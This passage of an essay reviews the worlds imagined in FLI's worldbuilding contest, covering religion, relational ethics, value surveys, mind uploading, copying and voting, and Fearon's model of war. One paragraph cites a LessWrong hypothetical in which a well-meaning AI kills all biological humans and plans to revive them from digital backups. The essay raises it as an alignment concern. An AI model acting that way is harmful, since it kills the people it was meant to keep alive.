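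A preference for steady progress may also be a cultural value. In *When happy accidents spark creativity*, Epstein, Schroeder and Newman (2022) described an event at the MIT Media Lab where pairs of visitors wrote 32 short visions of utopia. Some wanted wind turbines and futuristic space suits, and others wanted local economies and traditional medicine. Epstein and colleagues noted that people usually imagine utopia as a society that has grown out of the present one, whereas many Indigenous cultures value a lasting balance between people and the rest of nature. FLI's own example of a figure for the timeline was a 25% rise in GDP, and a world that valued staying the same would have been hard to describe in that format.

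### The sector formerly known as religion

The Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) put the share of people worldwide who identify with a religion at 75.8% in 2020, down less than one percentage point in a decade. So it matters what becomes of religion in a good future, and Wood deserves credit for choosing it when FLI asked entrants to pick a sector that AI had transformed and suggested ones like transport and finance.

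In his answer, science and conflicts between faiths have weakened religion. People gain freedom but lose their larger purposes, and many fall into egotism or consumerism. In the 2020s, transhumanism (the movement to improve people with technology) begins to fill the gap by offering the end of ageing and "technological resurrection". Later, people meet the founders of religions in virtual reality, with new hallucinogenic drugs to enrich the experience. What was "formerly known as 'religion'" revives, and by 2043 new mystical philosophies are spreading.

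A believer would probably say that this leaves out God. Wood describes how religion gives people purpose, moral examples and intense experiences. Christians and Muslims generally think their religion does this because it is true, and that they owe God worship whether or not it makes them feel better. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on AI, warns that putting something humans made in God's place is idolatry. In Wood's 2045, people say "Thank AGI!" when their golf fits into the schedule, and they give the AGI 72 days a year, 20 more than a weekly Sabbath would take.

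The simulated founders raise a more practical problem. Sunni and Shia Muslims have disagreed for nearly fourteen centuries about who should have succeeded Muhammad, and anyone who met a simulated Muhammad could ask him. His answer would come from a model that someone had built from disputed texts, and the builder would have more religious authority than any living cleric. Many Muslims also object to pictures of Muhammad, so a talking likeness would be unlikely to renew their faith.

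A Buddhist might instead object to the "deep love of life" that makes Wood's characters expect at least another hundred years of it. In most Buddhist teaching, craving for continued existence is one of the causes of suffering. A longer life gives someone more time to overcome that craving, but doesn't by itself end the suffering.

Much of religious life is also more routine than this. People fast, bring food to the sick, keep rules they find inconvenient and sit next to neighbours they didn't choose. Wood had only 250 words, and nothing in his world forbids these practices, since his "liberty" includes more choice of personal philosophy. But an author could show religious practice in one scene, for example by having Patricia's golf partner miss the game because it is Friday and she is at the mosque.

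### Ubuntu, Confucian roles and Africanfuturism

Criticism of this kind is more useful when it comes with an alternative, and several well-developed ones exist.

Ubuntu is a southern African idea that people often sum up as "a person is a person through other persons". The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti defended a strong version of a related view in *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984). He argued that people become full persons gradually, by taking on obligations in a community, and that they can fail to. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi applied ubuntu to AI. He argued that the field has inherited a view of people as rational individuals, and that this makes it easy to overlook harm to relationships.

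Ubuntu, the idea that people become persons through others, would change both the AI adviser and the penalties in Wood's training system. In *Computing Counsel*, each group of AIs forms around one person. An ubuntu version might serve a household or a street. If a man asked it how to get out of a loan to his cousin, it would tell him what the cousin stood to lose. In Wood's system, each penalty cuts a person off a little more. A community guided by ubuntu would be more likely to send someone to find out what was wrong.

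The obvious worry about communal values is how they affect a person whom the community dislikes. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought that Menkiti had gone too far, and defended a moderate communitarianism in which individuals keep rights against the group. South Africa's Constitutional Court has shown how an African communal value can protect the individual from the majority. When it abolished the death penalty in 1995, several judges appealed to ubuntu, and the court accepted that most South Africans might want to keep executions.

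Confucian role ethics also starts from relationships, but it makes particular roles central. Roger Ames, in *Confucian Role Ethics* (2011), and Henry Rosemont, in *Against Individualism* (2015), argue that people are made up of the roles they live, such as daughter, teacher and friend, and that being good means living those roles well. Other scholars think Confucius is closer to Aristotle, and emphasize character over roles. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people call it filial to feed their parents, when they also feed their dogs and horses, and he suggests that respect makes the difference.

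An engineer would consider the problem of the Indonesian grandfather in *Crossing Points* solved if his health software understood his dialect, but a Confucian would want to know whether his grandchildren still came to see him. In *Rituals and Machines* (2019), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong worried that people who deal with machines instead of each other will lose the practice through which they become good. So a Confucian future might have AI do the paperwork and heavy lifting while families got time off work to provide the care. Since 2013, Chinese law has required people who live apart from their elderly parents to visit or contact them often, and people would have few excuses not to in a society with almost no paid work. Wood's Patricia does fairly well by the Confucian standard, since her great-grandson calls, arranges a party and comes to the concert.

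Critics usually object that the people at the bottom bear the burden of Confucian roles. In practice, care has mostly fallen to daughters and daughters-in-law. A story that adopted this ethic would have to show either sons doing the washing or machines doing the worst of the care work, and using machines would raise Wong's worry again.

The Nigerian-American novelist Nnedi Okorafor defined Africanfuturism in a 2019 blog post as science fiction that is rooted in African culture, history and viewpoints and does not put the West at the centre. She used the fictional country of Wakanda to explain how it differs from Afrofuturism. Wakanda would build its first outpost in Oakland, California, in an Afrofuturist story, and in a neighbouring African country in an Africanfuturist one.

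Applying this to a worldbuild would change who trades with whom and where inventions come from. The story would start in Lagos, and the characters might only hear about the balance of power between Washington, Brussels and Beijing on the news. The values would not necessarily be communal, though. In Okorafor's "Mother of Invention" (2018), friends and family have shunned a pregnant woman in Nigeria because the father is married to someone else, and her smart house looks after her instead.

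Other Kenyan futures are just as hard to predict from a theory of African values. Nation's *What will Kirinyaga look like in 2125?* (2026) describes a virtual town by the artist San'aa Njeeri, whose earlier pictures of Maasai elders among the galaxies treated tradition "not as relic, but as future". In *My crystal ball into Kenya's Vision 2055*, Iraki (2025) instead looks forward to a new capital, a ten-lane highway, a 1,000 km/h train and a ceremony to declare Kenya a developed country. An editor who rejected Iraki's column as insufficiently African would defeat the purpose of asking Africans about their hopes for the future.

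### What people say they want

Defenders of the community-written futures can reply, with good evidence, that people outside the West also value long life, plenty and freedom.

Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi, in *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), compared how people rank ten kinds of value, using national samples from 13 countries and samples of teachers and students from more than 50. The rankings were very similar, usually with benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) at the top, and power, tradition and stimulation at the bottom. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. The societies judged the behaviour good in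 961 of 962 cases.

Support for democracy also extends well beyond the West. The African survey network Afrobarometer reported in 2024 that 66% of people in 39 countries preferred democracy to any other kind of government. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects to treating such ideas as foreign to Africa, since Africans have argued for them and made them their own. Rulers' policies are also a poor guide to a culture's values. The Taliban bar girls from secondary school, yet more than nine in ten Afghans surveyed by UN Women in 2025 said girls should be able to continue their schooling. When Wood has people give up the "right" to keep their daughters out of school, he is not obviously imposing anything on them.

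In recent surveys, people in several Asian countries were more positive about AI than people in the US, which hardly fits the picture of an optimistic West and a cautious rest of the world. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the US. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the US and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. Barkett claims that the public in the global South is more inclined to precaution and local control than the companies are in their essays. These surveys don't quite contradict that, since people can be hopeful about AI products and still want local control of them. But one of the two works Barkett cites for the claim compares nuclear power in the US and South Korea, which is weak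 evidence about the global South.

The Ipsos figures probably exaggerate the difference, because online samples in poorer countries overrepresent young, urban and educated people. Few people in the poorer countries Pew covered had heard much about AI. In a 2019 survey of the British public by Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan, only two of eight common stories about AI produced more excitement than worry, one about AI making life easier and the other about AI extending life. The contestants seem to have picked hopes that ordinary people share, at least in Britain.

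People can agree on a list of values and still weigh them differently. Nearly everyone approves of helping relatives and values choosing for oneself, but the woman in Jakarta has to rank the two. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, visitors to a website made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Across 233 countries and territories, they tended to save more people rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries that included Japan and Taiwan, so somebody programming the car would have to choose how much weight to give age.

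### Leaving room for other ways of living

A liberal author can answer that nobody needs to settle the ranking. *To Light* has low-tech communities that decline the pill, and in *Digital Nations* people can join whichever nations suit them. Chandran Kukathas defended a political version of this idea in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), arguing that a society should let groups live by their own standards, including illiberal ones, as long as members are free to leave. If that works, individual choice makes room for other values instead of competing with them, and a devout village can share a planet with a city of virtual rock climbers.

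This is probably the best defence of the values in the stories, and it covers many cases. An author who took it seriously would show the village from the inside, with people who were happy there for their own reasons. Leaving can be hard, as Riesen's question about the child in the surfing town suggests, but it can also be too easy. A tradition in which children look after their parents depends on most children staying. If every eighteen-year-old has a free flight, a guaranteed income and an AI that can find them a life they would like better, the tradition may disappear without anyone attacking it, since parents can't choose whether their children stay.

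The AI might also favor Western values. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey. They found that the more a country differed culturally from the US, the less its people's answers resembled the models' (a correlation of about −0.70). Those models are old, and later ones may do better, but any AI adviser has to start with some default values.

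One solution is to let communities train their own AI. The UNDP, the UN's development agency, has a scenario set in one of Asia's new capitals, where a centre trains AI on local heritage as well as modern courses and uses it to teach farming and business. A village or a mosque could do the same for advice. But someone in the Jakarta household still has to choose which adviser to install, and the parents and daughter may want different ones.

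## Mind uploading and indefinite life

A family that can't agree on an AI adviser will probably also disagree about how long to live and in what form. In Wood's 2045 very few people die, and in *To Light* a person can stop being biological altogether, though FLI's rules required neither.

Stories use words like "uploading" and "immortality" for at least four different things:

| Process | What happens to the original brain | Example |
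|---|---|---|
| Slowed or reversed ageing | It stays, in better repair | Brightmoss, the pill in *To Light* |
| Gradual replacement | Artificial parts take over its work bit by bit | Richard Ngo's "The Gentle Romance" |
| Copying into software | A scanner records it, and may destroy it | "Friendship is Optimal" |
| A replica built from other people's memories | It was lost long ago | The husband in Wood's "Patricia" |

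Yass thought a drug that could cure nearly everything would have to be alive. In the Future of Life Institute's *What if AI-enabled life extension allowed some people to live forever?*, he explained that he chose the gentle name Brightmoss so that fewer people would be scared of it. The name only partly reassures people, even in his fictional world. After Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, described a fungal organism living inside people's bodies, Yass commented that the claim that Brightmoss comes from a flesh-eating fungus is a rumour from the screenless retreats.

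*To Light* also has "tempering", which moves a person's memories, personality and behaviour into a stronger and more flexible form. It could belong in the second or third row of the table. Yass told the Future of Life Institute that tempering was basically mind uploading, but that he had "no concrete ideas" about how it would work because nobody could know yet. He disliked the word "uploading" because it suggests sending a file to a computer, and today's computers couldn't run a human brain.

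Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "The Gentle Romance" in 2025. In the story, a man gets an AI assistant with his augmented-reality glasses. It learns to anticipate him, he comes to rely on it, and the two merge over a very long life.

### Record-holders who have already died

In Wood's timeline, the share of the world's people taking powerful anti-ageing drugs rises from 23% in 2031 to 99.2% in 2039. Cryonics, freezing the newly dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, grows even faster. One person in 100,000 has signed up in 2029, and 24%, or about two billion people, have by 2036, although nobody revives a frozen mammal until 2042. People who sign up then have a better reason than today's customers, since someone dying in 2036 might miss rejuvenation by only a couple of years.

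No living person with a verified age is old enough to set the timeline's longevity records. The first person to reach 125 does so in 2032, so she was born in 1907. But Ethel Caterham, who became the oldest living person with a verified age in April 2025, was born in August 1909, so nobody known to be alive can turn 125 before 2034. The people who reach 130 in 2038 and 135 in 2043 would also have been born before Caterham.

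Even a complete cure for ageing would not make anyone immortal. An American in their mid-twenties has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year, mostly from accidents, violence and drugs. If everybody kept that risk forever, half would die within about 690 years. So Wood's characters are quite modest in expecting "at least another hundred years".

### One world in eight

Only one of the eight winning worlds, *To Light*, clearly has uploading as a main feature. *Core Central* comes close, because its AGI grows out of brain simulation. But in the Future of Life Institute's *What if global challenges led to a more centralized world?*, Burden said the idea was to work out the general wiring of the human mind and train a new system on that plan, without necessarily putting any particular person into a computer. The digital people in *Digital Nations* also have brain-like designs, but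 engineers raise them from scratch.

In *Computing Counsel*, which Mark L shared with the Future of Life Institute, people stay biological but change themselves with a neurochemical treatment that resets their desires. It cures people who can't stop watching AI-made shows, and a movement of modern ascetics uses it to remove their sex drive.

Seven of the eight teams didn't make uploading central, though an upload may appear somewhere in their timelines. So the complaint that these futures all end in a computer doesn't fit the contest. It fits some of the best-known LessWrong fiction much better, but stories like Ngo's can't be used to estimate how common uploads are, because they are famous partly for their uploads. The deadline probably explains some of the difference, since contestants had to make their worlds plausible by 2045 and Ngo had no such limit. FLI has also rewarded digital characters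 before. *Mildred 302.0* (Burke, 2019), which won a short fiction contest that FLI sponsored with the group Sapiens Plurum, begins with Mildred giving a "digital sigh" about how slow her grandparents are.

Stories that treat uploading as a happy ending rely on four premises:

1. A mind can run on something other than a biological brain.
2. The mind that results is conscious.
3. It is the same person as before.
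4. Life in that form is good.

If the second premise is false, no one in Celestia's pony world experiences anything. If only the third is false, everyone who agreed to go there has died, and the happy inhabitants are new people.

### From a fly to a person

To emulate a brain, researchers first have to map its wiring, usually by cutting the brain into very thin slices and photographing them with an electron microscope. Then they have to learn what each connection does, partly by recording living neurons, and run a model of the whole brain.

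The best complete maps of brain wiring are of fruit flies. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and around 50 million connections. A year later another team released a map of a male's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. Researchers have mapped only pieces of mammal brains. In April 2025 the MICrONS project described its map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 84,000 neurons and 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the brain FlyWire mapped.

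Simulating a brain is harder than mapping it. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons, in 1986, but nobody has yet built a model that behaves like the worm in every respect. Philip Shiu and colleagues' simulation of the fly brain, also published in 2024, did better than many people expected and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a version of this model steering a simulated fly body, but separate software had to work the legs because the FlyWire map stops at the neck.

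Shiu's model also treats all neurons as basically alike, and it can't learn, so a person uploaded this way couldn't form new memories.

The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, put it at about $16,500 per neuron in the original work on the worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. When Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for a paper published in 2025, the median forecasts for a successful emulation were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. FLI's worlds are set in 2045, about 80 years before the median forecast for a human.

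Under the contest's rules, authors can reasonably reply that AGI could do much of the research. AI already does most of the tracing of neurons through the images. The first premise looks fairly safe over a century or two, but whether it holds by 2045 depends almost entirely on how much AI speeds up neuroscience.

### Is anyone in there?

A perfect emulation would say it was conscious, because the person it copied would have said so. That makes the second premise very hard to test.

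The philosopher David Chalmers offered the best-known argument that an uploaded mind would be conscious in 1995. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then replace the others one by one until none are left. She behaves the same throughout. If she ends up unconscious, either her experience vanished all at once when a single neuron was replaced, or it gradually faded while she went on sincerely saying that the sunset looked as red as ever. Chalmers found both hard to believe, so he concluded that she would probably still be conscious.

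Supporters of integrated information theory disagree, at least about software. They think consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect each other. An ordinary computer has a different physical structure from a brain, so on their theory it would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect simulation of one. The theory is controversial, but Chalmers's argument does work better for the woman with the chips than for a program on a rented server, because the chips take over the neurons' physical functions.

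In Wood's world, the AGI "convincingly explains" in 2037 that it is not sentient and that its structure is very different from that of a biological consciousness. If it is right, Patricia's simulated husband is presumably a performance with no sentience behind it. Yass might doubt this, since he said in his interview that an actor who plays heartbreak "probably" creates real suffering on some level.

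### The original gets up from the chair

In "Friendship is Optimal", uploading destroys the brain. This benefits Celestia, because the original person doesn't remain on Earth to say that the upload didn't work.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes an inconvenient case, in which the original person survives being copied. A scanner on Earth records every cell of a man's body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica. Older scanners destroyed the person being scanned, and everyone called the process travel. The new scanner leaves the man alive but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live. He talks to his replica, who promises to love his wife, look after his children and finish his book.

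Now suppose that Celestia's scanner left the brain unharmed. A customer sits down, the machine hums, and she gets up again, still in a shopping centre, while a pony with all her memories wakes up in Equestria. The argument then goes like this:

1. The woman and the pony are two people. One can be hungry while the other isn't.
2. If both were the original customer, they would have to be the same person as each other, which they aren't.
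3. So at most one of them is the original, and the woman with the original brain has the better claim.
4. The pony's mind is exactly what it would have been if the scanner had destroyed the brain.
5. So either the pony isn't the customer in the destructive case, or whether the pony is her depends on somebody else having died in the chair.

Both conclusions are uncomfortable. Parfit's response was that identity isn't what matters. He thought people should care about psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, and the pony has this whatever happens in the shopping centre. On this view, the man with the damaged heart faces something about as good as ordinary survival. Parfit said he found the idea liberating, but most people in the man's position would still want their heart treated.

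Several philosophers disagree with him. Eric Olson argued in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living organism. On that view, uploading could not transfer a person, however good the copy, because a scanner moves only information and leaves the organism where it was. Mark Johnston accepted that identity might not matter in a rare case with two equally good candidates for being the original person, but denied that this tells us much about ordinary life, where there is only one. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27% thought the person would survive.

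Ngo's slow merging leaves no one behind in the chair, which may be why it feels gentler. But slowness doesn't guarantee survival either. Parfit also imagined a long series of operations, each changing only a few cells, that turns him into a replica of Greta Garbo. No single operation seems to kill him, yet by the end he is clearly gone. Whether Ngo's man survives depends on how much of him is left in the merged mind, and going slowly only makes it harder for him to notice what he has lost.

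A well-intentioned superintelligent AI could get this wrong too. In a LessWrong discussion of *The best of all possible worlds*, a reader considered an AI that kills all biological humans and plans to bring them back later from digital backups. The reader suggested that the AI might be mistaken about what a person is, rather than about what is good. Aligning an AI with the goal of keeping people alive doesn't help much if it counts a backup as a person.

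Wood's replica is the clearest failure of the third premise. James died in 2003, long before anybody could scan him, so an AGI agent interviews everyone who remembers him and searches Patricia's memories while she sleeps. Anything James never told anyone is gone. Many different men could have left the same impressions on his family, and the agent cannot know which of them he was. A replica built largely from Patricia's memories also can't correct her when she misremembers something, as her husband of 48 years would have. Byron warns her that the figure is "not real, of course", but the story then says it calls her name "in the way that only James could do", which seems to contradict his warning.

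Whether to try uploading also depends on how much life a person has to lose. Someone with a month to live risks very little by trying a scanner that might not preserve them, while a healthy thirty-year-old would lose decades of life if Olson is right. The pairing in *To Light* is sensible because anyone taking Brightmoss can wait through a few centuries of debate before trying tempering, though they would be risking a much longer life by then.

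### Whether it would be a good life

Yass expected long lives to be good because he had found life richer as he went on and thought people get better at living. That is plausible for somebody with friends and interests, though he was extrapolating from a few decades to forever.

*I once fell for the fantasy of uploading ourselves* (The Star, 2022) is by a writer who had also wanted to leave her body behind. Her parents came from different cultures, and she felt like "a cyborg of incompatible substances" who had to choose between them. She now calls uploading a dangerous myth. Her experience points to a possible difficulty for the fourth premise, since someone might want to be uploaded because of a problem that the upload would still have.

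In most of these stories, the quality of a digital life depends less on the person living it than on how many others share the same computers and who they are.

### A thousand and one votes

Suppose a town has 1,000 voters and one of them, an upload, makes 1,000 copies of herself the week before an election. If the copies can vote, she and her copies have 1,001 of the 2,000 votes, enough to outvote the other 999 residents even if they all turn out and vote together.

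People have always been able to gain voters by having children, but children take 18 years to reach voting age and then vote as they please. An upload's copies would agree with it on nearly everything, at least until they had lived apart for a while.

Some of the other forms of government in the contest worlds have the same problem. If a citizens' panel were drawn by lot, as in *AI for the People*, copies of the same woman would on average fill half the seats. They would have little influence on the betting markets in *Peace Through Prophecy*, where influence depends on money rather than the number of people, but that world still elects the legislators who decide what to bet on. Copying also causes trouble for Yass's equal shares of the universe. If every copy gets a new share, anyone can claim more wealth by copying themselves, but if the copies split one share, the millionth copy starts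 life with almost nothing and never agreed to it.

A town could give each original person one vote to divide among their copies. That works in the first week, but thirty years later the copies have different friends, jobs and politics, and each of them has a thousandth of a vote. Making new copies wait 18 years to vote would only delay the problem. The town could also license copying, an option Bostrom and Carl Shulman considered in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), which points out that unlimited copying is incompatible with one person, one vote. Licensing is probably the best of these options, though it gives the government control over who may reproduce, and over computers that might be in another country.

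Stories usually skip all this, perhaps because their uploads rarely copy themselves. Celestia's ponies never have to worry about elections.

### Cheap copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson examines in unusual detail what would happen if ems, or emulated human brains, could be copied. Suppose an em accountant earns $50 an hour and the computer that runs her costs $1 an hour. She can copy herself, rent a second computer and take another client. Every other accountant can do the same, and they undercut each other until the wage is just above $1. The same happens in every other job an em can do, so wages fall to subsistence.

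Hanson expected most ems (emulated human brains) to descend from a few hundred exceptionally productive people. They would typically run about a thousand times faster than a biological brain, and the economy might double every month or so. Many copies would exist for only a few hours to finish a task. Biological humans would retire, and those with investments would live on them.

He didn't think of this as hell. An em living at subsistence has to pay for hardware but doesn't face hunger or disease, and a virtual palace costs little more than a virtual cell. Employers would also have selected the ems partly because they liked working. But an em who stopped liking it would have few options, since her employer could replace her the same afternoon with a copy from before she lost interest.

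Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more hopeful about the same technology in his essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). Digital people could live without disease or material poverty, in environments where nobody could physically hurt them. They might also learn much more about how to live. A woman who couldn't decide between medicine and music could have one copy try each, and the copies could compare their experiences. His hopes were conditional, and he warned that whoever controlled the computers might keep a society the same for billions of years, with a leader who never died.

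Hanson and Karnofsky disagree mostly about rules. Hanson asked what unrestricted competition would produce, while Karnofsky asked what would be possible if digital people had enforced human rights. Wages stay up only if something limits the number of copies, and a town needs the same limit to keep its elections meaningful. A good digital future would therefore depend heavily on a law limiting copying. Every jurisdiction would have to keep that law, because one that didn't could fill jobs worldwide with copies of its own workers.

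Hanson also assumed that ems would arrive before any other kind of AI could do most human work. The opposite now looks far more likely, and FLI's rules guaranteed it. If ordinary AI can do the accounts for ten cents an hour, an em who costs a dollar an hour to run won't find clients even at subsistence wages. The upload in the town would then have no commercial reason to copy herself, though her copies could still win her the election.

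## War, rivalry and lasting disagreement

A worldwide limit on copying minds would need every government to sign a treaty and keep it, including governments that distrust each other. Most of the stories assume that states can cooperate like this by 2045. Several explain how states learned to do so, with explanations ranging from a decade of scares to a virtual tournament.

A world that an author calls peaceful might lack any of four things: major wars, which are fought between great powers or devastate a large part of the world; smaller wars, including civil wars and border clashes; rivalry between states that compete for allies, technology or weapons without fighting; and disagreement about how to live. The Future of Life Institute ruled out only major wars, so an entry could have included a civil war in central Africa, an arms race in orbit and a heated argument about anti-ageing drugs.

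Even the ban on major war is a plausible condition. *Great power conflict*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice to people who want to do good, estimates about a one-in-three chance of a new great power war in roughly the next 30 years. If that risk were spread evenly, the world would have about a 73% chance of avoiding one from 2022 to 2045. The profile also warns that advanced AI could shift the balance of power in ways that make war more likely.

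### Peace after a scare

Wood's 2020s also include crises other than the near misses between states. In 2023, AI-driven fake news sets off riots that kill more than 10,000 people. In 2024, an offshoot of ISIS releases an engineered virus, and in 2025 a rushed attempt to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight sets governments against each other. Every crisis has a good result. The riots get people interested in the Singularity Principles, the virus leads to international commitments, and the dispute over reflecting sunlight ends in shared action on the climate. After the cyber battle over Taiwan, the nations of the world commit "more seriously than before" to avoiding another, and nobody in the timeline responds to a crisis by building more weapons.

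In *Peace Through Prophecy*, the scare is the Flash Crash War of 2038. AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea detect ambiguous manoeuvres and advise their forces to deploy more aggressively. Each side's system interprets the other's deployments as a threat, and for about a day the US and China each believe the other is invading. High-level talks end the panic, and in 2040 the superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords, which put the leading AI projects under one international effort.

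Fear sometimes produces agreements. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the US and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the Soviet Union spent the next two decades building its arsenal until it had more warheads than the US. Israel and Iran, which fight a cyber war in Wood's 2024, fought a real one with missiles and air strikes in June 2025. It stopped after twelve days when they agreed to a ceasefire, but they didn't sign a treaty.

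Wood modelled his monitoring agreement on earlier ones that set up regular independent checks on chemical and biological weapons, but such checks exist only for chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the US rejected the draft. Governments refuse inspectors partly because inspectors also see other things, such as a drug company's trade secrets.

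Wood's answer to this is monitoring software that uses cryptography so that nobody with access to the data gains an improper advantage. This is a better idea than relying on leaders to stay frightened, because it removes a reason to refuse monitoring. Cryptographers can already prove some facts about a dataset without revealing the data, but they can't prove that a government has included all its laboratories.

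### A tournament, a disarming force and a single state

The *Crossing Points* team didn't expect people to become less aggressive. In their world, an AGI places stockpiles and trade routes to reduce tension between countries, which then compete for control of the AGI. The AGI has anticipated this and creates a virtual war space, where countries fight for shares that give them a say in how it is updated. Czech told the Future of Life Institute that the idea was Ogston's, and that it sounded to her like betting on sport. Everyone has a share to put behind a country, such as China or Russia, and the country gets virtual assets to fight with. She compared it to the Olympics, and Riesen compared it to the board game Risk.

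The HARMONIC AGI Team, whose entry was not among the eight, imagined a "Jedi Force Framework" for the 2030s. In it, anonymous engineers working without a central command build a weapon that can disarm and disable other weapons, and war gradually becomes pointless. Politicians also get AI tools that compare their positions with historical ones and estimate where their own will lead.

The Jedi weapon might well end wars between armies if it worked perfectly and was in trustworthy hands, but an imperfect version could start them. A country that expects its missiles to stop working soon has a reason to use them before then. The United States and the Soviet Union took this danger seriously enough to sign a treaty in 1972 limiting their missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. The engineers' anonymity increases the danger, since no government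 could know whose weapons they would disable next.

In *Core Central*, standoffs involving lethal autonomous weapons come before a vote on forming a single world state. Burden told the Future of Life Institute that people in small countries might find the merger reassuring, since the system would represent their wishes, while dictators would probably lose out. With only one state, there could be no wars between states, but a province that fought to leave would be fighting a civil war, and most wars today are already civil wars.

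### Would abundance end war?

Some of the optimism about peace rests on the idea that people fight because resources are scarce. The HARMONIC AGI Team listed AI's help with limited resources among its reasons for peace. If scarcity were the main cause of war, the cheap goods in these worlds would remove much of the need for diplomacy.

The political scientist James Fearon gave a different account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so two sides could always do better by agreeing at the start to the outcome they expect from the war. Fearon tried to explain why they sometimes fight anyway.

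Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning it all in a war, and each would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. War is therefore worth 40 to each side (half of 100, minus 10). Any peaceful split that gives both at least 40 is at least as good for both as war, so they could settle anywhere from 40–60 to 60–40. The range is 20 wide because a deal spares each side the loss of 10. Fearon considered three things that might still prevent a deal.

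The first is private information. Say that one state has a secret weapon that gives it a 75% chance of winning. War is worth 65 to it, but its rival still believes the odds are even and won't offer more than 60. The stronger state could reveal the weapon or just claim to be strong. But if it reveals the weapon, the rival might find a defence, and a weak state would also claim to be strong.

AI forecasting might help by giving both sides the same estimate of who would win, but the forecasters would need to know about the secret weapon. The essay *Possible worlds after prediction take off* reports no strong evidence that AI forecasts would dramatically change how states deal with each other, though they might gradually make cooperation easier. An inaccurate forecast could also do harm. *What are the externalities of predictions on wars*, a question posted on LessWrong, describes a market that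 slightly overestimates the chance that one great power will launch a nuclear first strike. Forecasters then expect the other power to consider striking preemptively, and each estimate raises the other.

The second is a commitment problem, which arises when a state can't make a believable promise about its future behaviour. Suppose both sides know that one state's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 20%, perhaps because its rival is about to have much better AI. War now is still worth 40 to the declining state. Later, war would be worth 70 to the rising state (80 minus 10), so it would not accept less than 70. That would leave the declining state with at most 30, so it prefers to fight now.

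Both states could still do better than war. The rising state would willingly promise its rival 45 forever, because that leaves it 55, while a war today is worth only 40 to it. But both sides know that once it is stronger, it can threaten war and demand new terms. The example depends on the rising state being unable to commit to compensating its rival or to hand over enough in advance.

Abundance can make this worse. The table shows what happens to the declining state when the prize or the costs change.

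| Prize | Cost of war to each side | War now is worth | Most it can get later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 30 | War is better by 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 490 | 210 | War is better by 280 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 300 | War is better by 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 40 | A deal is possible |

The declining state gains by fighting when the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, exceeds the two sides' combined costs. In the first row, the first amount is 30 and the costs are 20. If the world grows richer while the costs of war stay the same, the state has more to gain by fighting. If costs rise in proportion to the prize, the amounts grow but the state's choice stays the same.

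Abundance could still bring peace by giving people less to gain from war and more to lose. People who already have plenty benefit less from conquering territory, and those who expect to live for centuries lose more if they die in battle. *The puzzle of war*, an explainer of Fearon's model on the EA Forum, lists nuclear deterrence and the higher value people now put on life as reasons why large wars between states have become rarer. It also warns that leaders can be irrational or want unreasonable things. AI has the opposite effect if drones do the fighting, because a government can then start a war without sending its citizens to fight. Greater wealth also does little to reduce the value of security or of being the world's leading power.

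The speed of change also matters. If the declining state's chance fell only to 35%, it could get up to 45 later, more than the 40 it would get by fighting now. But the contest was about unusually fast change. One reader commented under the Future of Life Institute's announcement that, even without a singularity, a world with no unexpected power upsets seemed "a bit implausible". The rules also required India, Africa and South America to be rising quickly, so entrants had to describe shifting power and explain why nobody struck early.

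An outside enforcer could solve the commitment problem, and a trustworthy AGI might be a good one. Yass's shares of humanity's future resources would work similarly, since a state would have less reason to fear decline if its citizens had a secure claim to an equal portion. But whoever enforces the claim has to be stronger than the rising state, so control of the enforcer becomes worth fighting over, as it does in *Crossing Points*.

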